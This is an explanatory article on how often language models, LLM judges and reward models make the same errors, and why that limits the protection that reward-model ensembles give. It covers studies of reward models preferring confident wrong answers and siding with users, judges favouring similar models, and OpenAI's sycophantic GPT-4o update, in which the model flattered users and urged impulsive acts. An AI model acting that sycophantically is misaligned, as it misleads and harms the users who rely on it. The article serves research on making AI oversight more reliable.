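A developer who can't afford to pretrain several models can still build an ensemble from models released by other organisations. The protection this gives depends on how often those models are wrong in the same way. Researchers have measured these shared errors mostly in general language models and LLM judges, because they can easily run these on thousands of questions with known answers, and much less in trained reward models.

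### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to nine wrong options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

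Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Suppose that models which miss a question choose its three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. Two such models will choose the same wrong option 54 per cent of the time, even if they have nothing in common except the question. This agreement harms an ensemble whatever its cause, because members that make the same mistake can outvote the correct answer.

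In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Agreement also rose with accuracy. By the HELM estimates, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, rising to 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Picking the best model from each company may therefore lead to more agreement on errors than picking mediocre ones.

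Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap among 15 models. When several missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

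When two reward models misjudge the same pair of responses, they always make the same wrong choice, because only one of the two choices is wrong. The useful measurement is therefore how often they misjudge the same pair.

### Capability and architecture

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

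similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if there are ten options and each model assigns the correct one a probability of 60 per cent on average, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or 0.38. An observed agreement of 0.5 then gives a similarity of 0.20. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

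The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

They also tested whether a different architecture makes a model less similar to others. Most language models are transformers, which can refer back directly to every earlier part of a text. A Mamba model instead carries forward a compressed summary of the earlier text. The Falcon3 series includes both kinds, with about 7 billion parameters each.

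| Pair of models | Similarity, base versions | Similarity, instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among the base models, the two Falcon models were the most similar pair despite their different architectures, which supports this conclusion. But the same figures give some reason to vary architecture. In all four comparisons, Llama and Mistral were less than half as similar to Falcon Mamba as to the Falcon transformer. Capability may explain part of that difference, because the researchers matched Llama and Mistral in accuracy to Falcon Mamba but not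 to the Falcon transformer. The results also cover only one Mamba model, so they can't settle the question.

Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent). If several members of an ensemble resemble the policy, they may all overrate it.

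### Nine judges, about two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the overlap in a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took four tests of 1,000 items each. On MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two responses.

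| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those items, so a developer who trusted unanimous verdicts would have had no warning of these errors.

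Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation.

The reference labels could explain part of this result. For the first three tests, Kohli used the majority label from 100 people. If 55 people choose "neutral" and 45 choose "contradiction", nine judges that answer "contradiction" count as making nine shared errors, even though nearly half the people agree with them. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most.

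On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the overlap, but apparently not most of it.

RewardBench has fixed answers, but even a few wrong ones would make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose nine judges each err independently on 5 per cent of pairs, and 4 per cent of the reference answers are wrong. Nearly all the judges will seem to fail together on the mislabelled pairs. The measured correlation between their errors will be about 0.40, and the nine independent judges will appear to provide only 2.2 effective votes.

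In the example, a majority vote would match the reference answers 96 per cent of the time and a single judge only 91 per cent. The real panel, however, did worse than its best judge. Wrong reference answers alone would not cause that, unless the best judge had learned the benchmark's mistakes. Some of the shared error is therefore probably real, though the effective number may make it look larger than it is.

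The comparison with people is weaker. Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the judges. This estimate comes from simulated panels of ten people, with labels drawn at random from the pooled human answers. Because the same pool also determined the correct answer, a mistake that most people make counts as correct. The judges had no such advantage, so people may be less independent than these figures suggest.

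### Questions that every model gets wrong

An effective number summarizes pairwise correlations, which can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen counted these failures directly in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The code test used 18 models, and the multiple-choice science test used 52. The last column compares the observed rate with the rate predicted from the average pairwise correlation.

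| Test | Questions all models failed | Rate | Observed rate divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| Harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 3.1 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | – |
| Science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | – |

The ratio of 8.3 is high mainly because the pairwise correlation, and therefore the prediction, was lower on the harder mathematics. It does not mean that models failed together more often there. On MATH-500, the ratio grew from 1 for pairs of models to 2.5 for the whole pool, as Chen's probability model predicts.

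The zero for multiple-choice science is only weak reassurance, because even 52 models guessing blindly among four options would all miss a question only about once in three million times. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, about one in eight were missed by every model. Reward models score free text, so the version without options is closer to how they are used.

These counts are small, and a wrong answer key or a grading fault can make every model seem to fail at once. Chen regraded all the answers after finding that the first automatic grader had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Joint failure on a mathematics problem also differs somewhat from the failure that matters for an ensemble of reward models, because the language models may each give a different wrong answer, whereas an exploit requires all the reward models to overrate the same response.

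### How far this applies to trained reward models

Reward models start out as language models, so they probably begin with many of the errors that language models share. Preference training could then increase or reduce this overlap. Kohli's RewardBench result is the closest of these measurements to reward modelling, but it comes from prompted judges rather than trained reward models.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten leading reward models. Each model scored more than 7,300 things, people and concepts as candidates for the "greatest ever". The paper compared the resulting rankings with each other and with one from a website where volunteers repeatedly choose between two items. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.55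 between reward models but 0.29 between reward models and volunteers.

If we ignore ties, two reward models therefore put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the volunteers agree on about 65 per cent. If the models disagreed with the volunteers independently of each other, two models would both disagree with them on about 13 per cent of pairs, but the averages imply 24 per cent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

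That calculation counts every difference from the volunteers as an error, which is questionable. For example, the volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average and preferred answers such as "Unconditional love", and neither choice is plainly wrong. Still, the reward models resemble one another much more than they resemble the volunteers.

### Biases with the same direction, and biases that differ

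*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for known weaknesses. Three came from the AI company Skywork, which trained them in the same way on different base models. The fourth was a Llama-based model from the research institute Allen AI, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. An ensemble of these models would probably still favour overconfidence, however their scores were combined.

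The pattern was different for length. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, whereas several newer models penalised them so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. Averaging can cancel opposite biases, but the DeBERTa model would be a poor counterweight because, when answers were of ordinary length, it identified correct solutions to these mathematics problems no better than chance.

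Two other measurements show that both the base model and later training affect a reward model's behavior. The first is how often a reward model sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer, counting only questions it otherwise got right. The second is the correlation between the statement of confidence the reward model preferred (low, medium or high) and its accuracy, where higher is better.

| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
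|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58% | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 0.00 |

The two 8B Skywork models were much closer to each other on siding with the user than the two Llama-based models were, so later training seems to have mattered more than the base model for this bias. The confidence results instead grouped by base model, with both Llama-based models ahead of both Qwen-based ones. A developer who varies only the base model, or only the later training, may end up with reward models that share some biases.

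The rates do not show how often the models side with the user on the same question. If the five rates applied to the same set of questions, all five models would side with the user on about 1 per cent of them with independent errors, and on 24 per cent with completely overlapping errors.

### Preference training makes members more alike

In experiments published in 2026, Christian and colleagues tracked the difference in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models during training. The difference was largest at the start, shrank over roughly the first 4,000 steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without disappearing.

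More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. A Qwen-based model still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that group's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

Training every member of an ensemble longer on the same preferences may remove an unwanted bias from each base model, but it also removes some of the diversity the developer wanted from using different ones. The members then match the annotators more closely, including their mistakes. Training each member on separate preference data might avoid this.

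### The shared ancestry of public reward models

The ten models in the 2025 ranking study came from five developers, but all used Llama 3 or Gemma 2 as a base. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on the RewardBench leaderboard directly or indirectly used the same base model or had very similar training data. If those 16 form one related group, a developer who picks three of the 20 at random has a 91 per cent chance of getting at least two related models.

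One source of overlap between released reward models is a set of 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork published in 2024. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, both trained on this set. Any mistakes or poisoned examples in those pairs could have affected both models, even though they would look independent to a developer who checked only the base models.

The figure of 16 describes the leaderboard in mid-2025 and may not hold for today's models. But older data can carry over into newer models. For the newer Skywork series, developers started from a version of the same 80,000 pairs, gathered millions more from over 40 public sources, and trained eight reward models on the 26 million pairs they selected. Other developers can download many of the same sources, so even reward models from unrelated companies may share much of their preference data.

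### How developers combine human, AI and rule-based signals

The Skywork developers combine several judges while preparing the training data. In the first stage, people check a small set of preference pairs. A group of language models then labels further pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Each model answers several times, and the developers merge the answers, first within each model and then across models. They train a reward model on the result, find the human-checked pairs it gets wrong, and collect more pairs like them for the next round.

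The second stage uses no human labels. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked data help select pairs from a much larger collection. Language models relabel some of the remaining pairs.

Liu and colleagues say they merged several models' labels to reduce bias from any single model. Merging can remove one model's mistakes, but a mistake shared by most of the models would remain in the merged labels. All eight reward models then learn from those labels, so combining the reward models afterwards could not correct it.

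The human labels are not fully separate from the AI labels either. The rules require annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and allow them to consult leading language models, though they must make the final decision themselves. This probably makes the labels more accurate, but an annotator may accept a plausible error from the same kind of model that provides the AI labels.

Rule-based checks provide a more clearly different signal. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests, without relying on any model's judgement. These checks can also fail, such as when the tests miss a fault, but they don't reward a confident tone. Liu and colleagues note that rule-based checks can't capture more complex preferences, so developers still need reward models for open-ended answers.

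OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broader mix of reward signals. During reinforcement learning, the company scores responses with signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. The signals and their relative weights determine what the policy learns.

When developers combine reward signals for different qualities, such as safety and user satisfaction, the signals may disagree even if both are accurate. Disagreement is therefore a less useful warning of error than it is in an ensemble whose members all estimate the same thing. A rule such as taking the minimum makes sense only if the developer has put the signals on a meaningful common scale.

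### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy.

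Invented scores show how this can happen:

| Response | Primary signal | User ratings | Average, ratings at 20% weight | Average, ratings at 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The primary signal scores the honest response 0.4 points higher than the flattering one. Giving user ratings a weight of 20 per cent cuts this lead to 0.22, and at 50 per cent the flattering response scores higher. The primary signal is still as accurate, but it has less influence on the result. Using each response's lowest score would not help here, because that score is 0.6 for the flattering response and 0.5 for the honest one.

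OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company did not publish the weights or a test that isolated the new signal. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that each looked beneficial alone. The case is good evidence that adding a signal can weaken an existing safeguard, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

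The checks before release also failed together. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please users could score well on both the reward and the trials. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

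OpenAI has since said it will add one and will treat problems with model behaviour as reasons to block a release. Its account describes testing many training changes separately before combining them and evaluating the finished model. It does not mention measuring how often the reward signals are wrong on the same responses, or how that changes as the policy is trained on those signals. Other developers may measure this privately, but one company's account of one failed update can't show how common such tests are.
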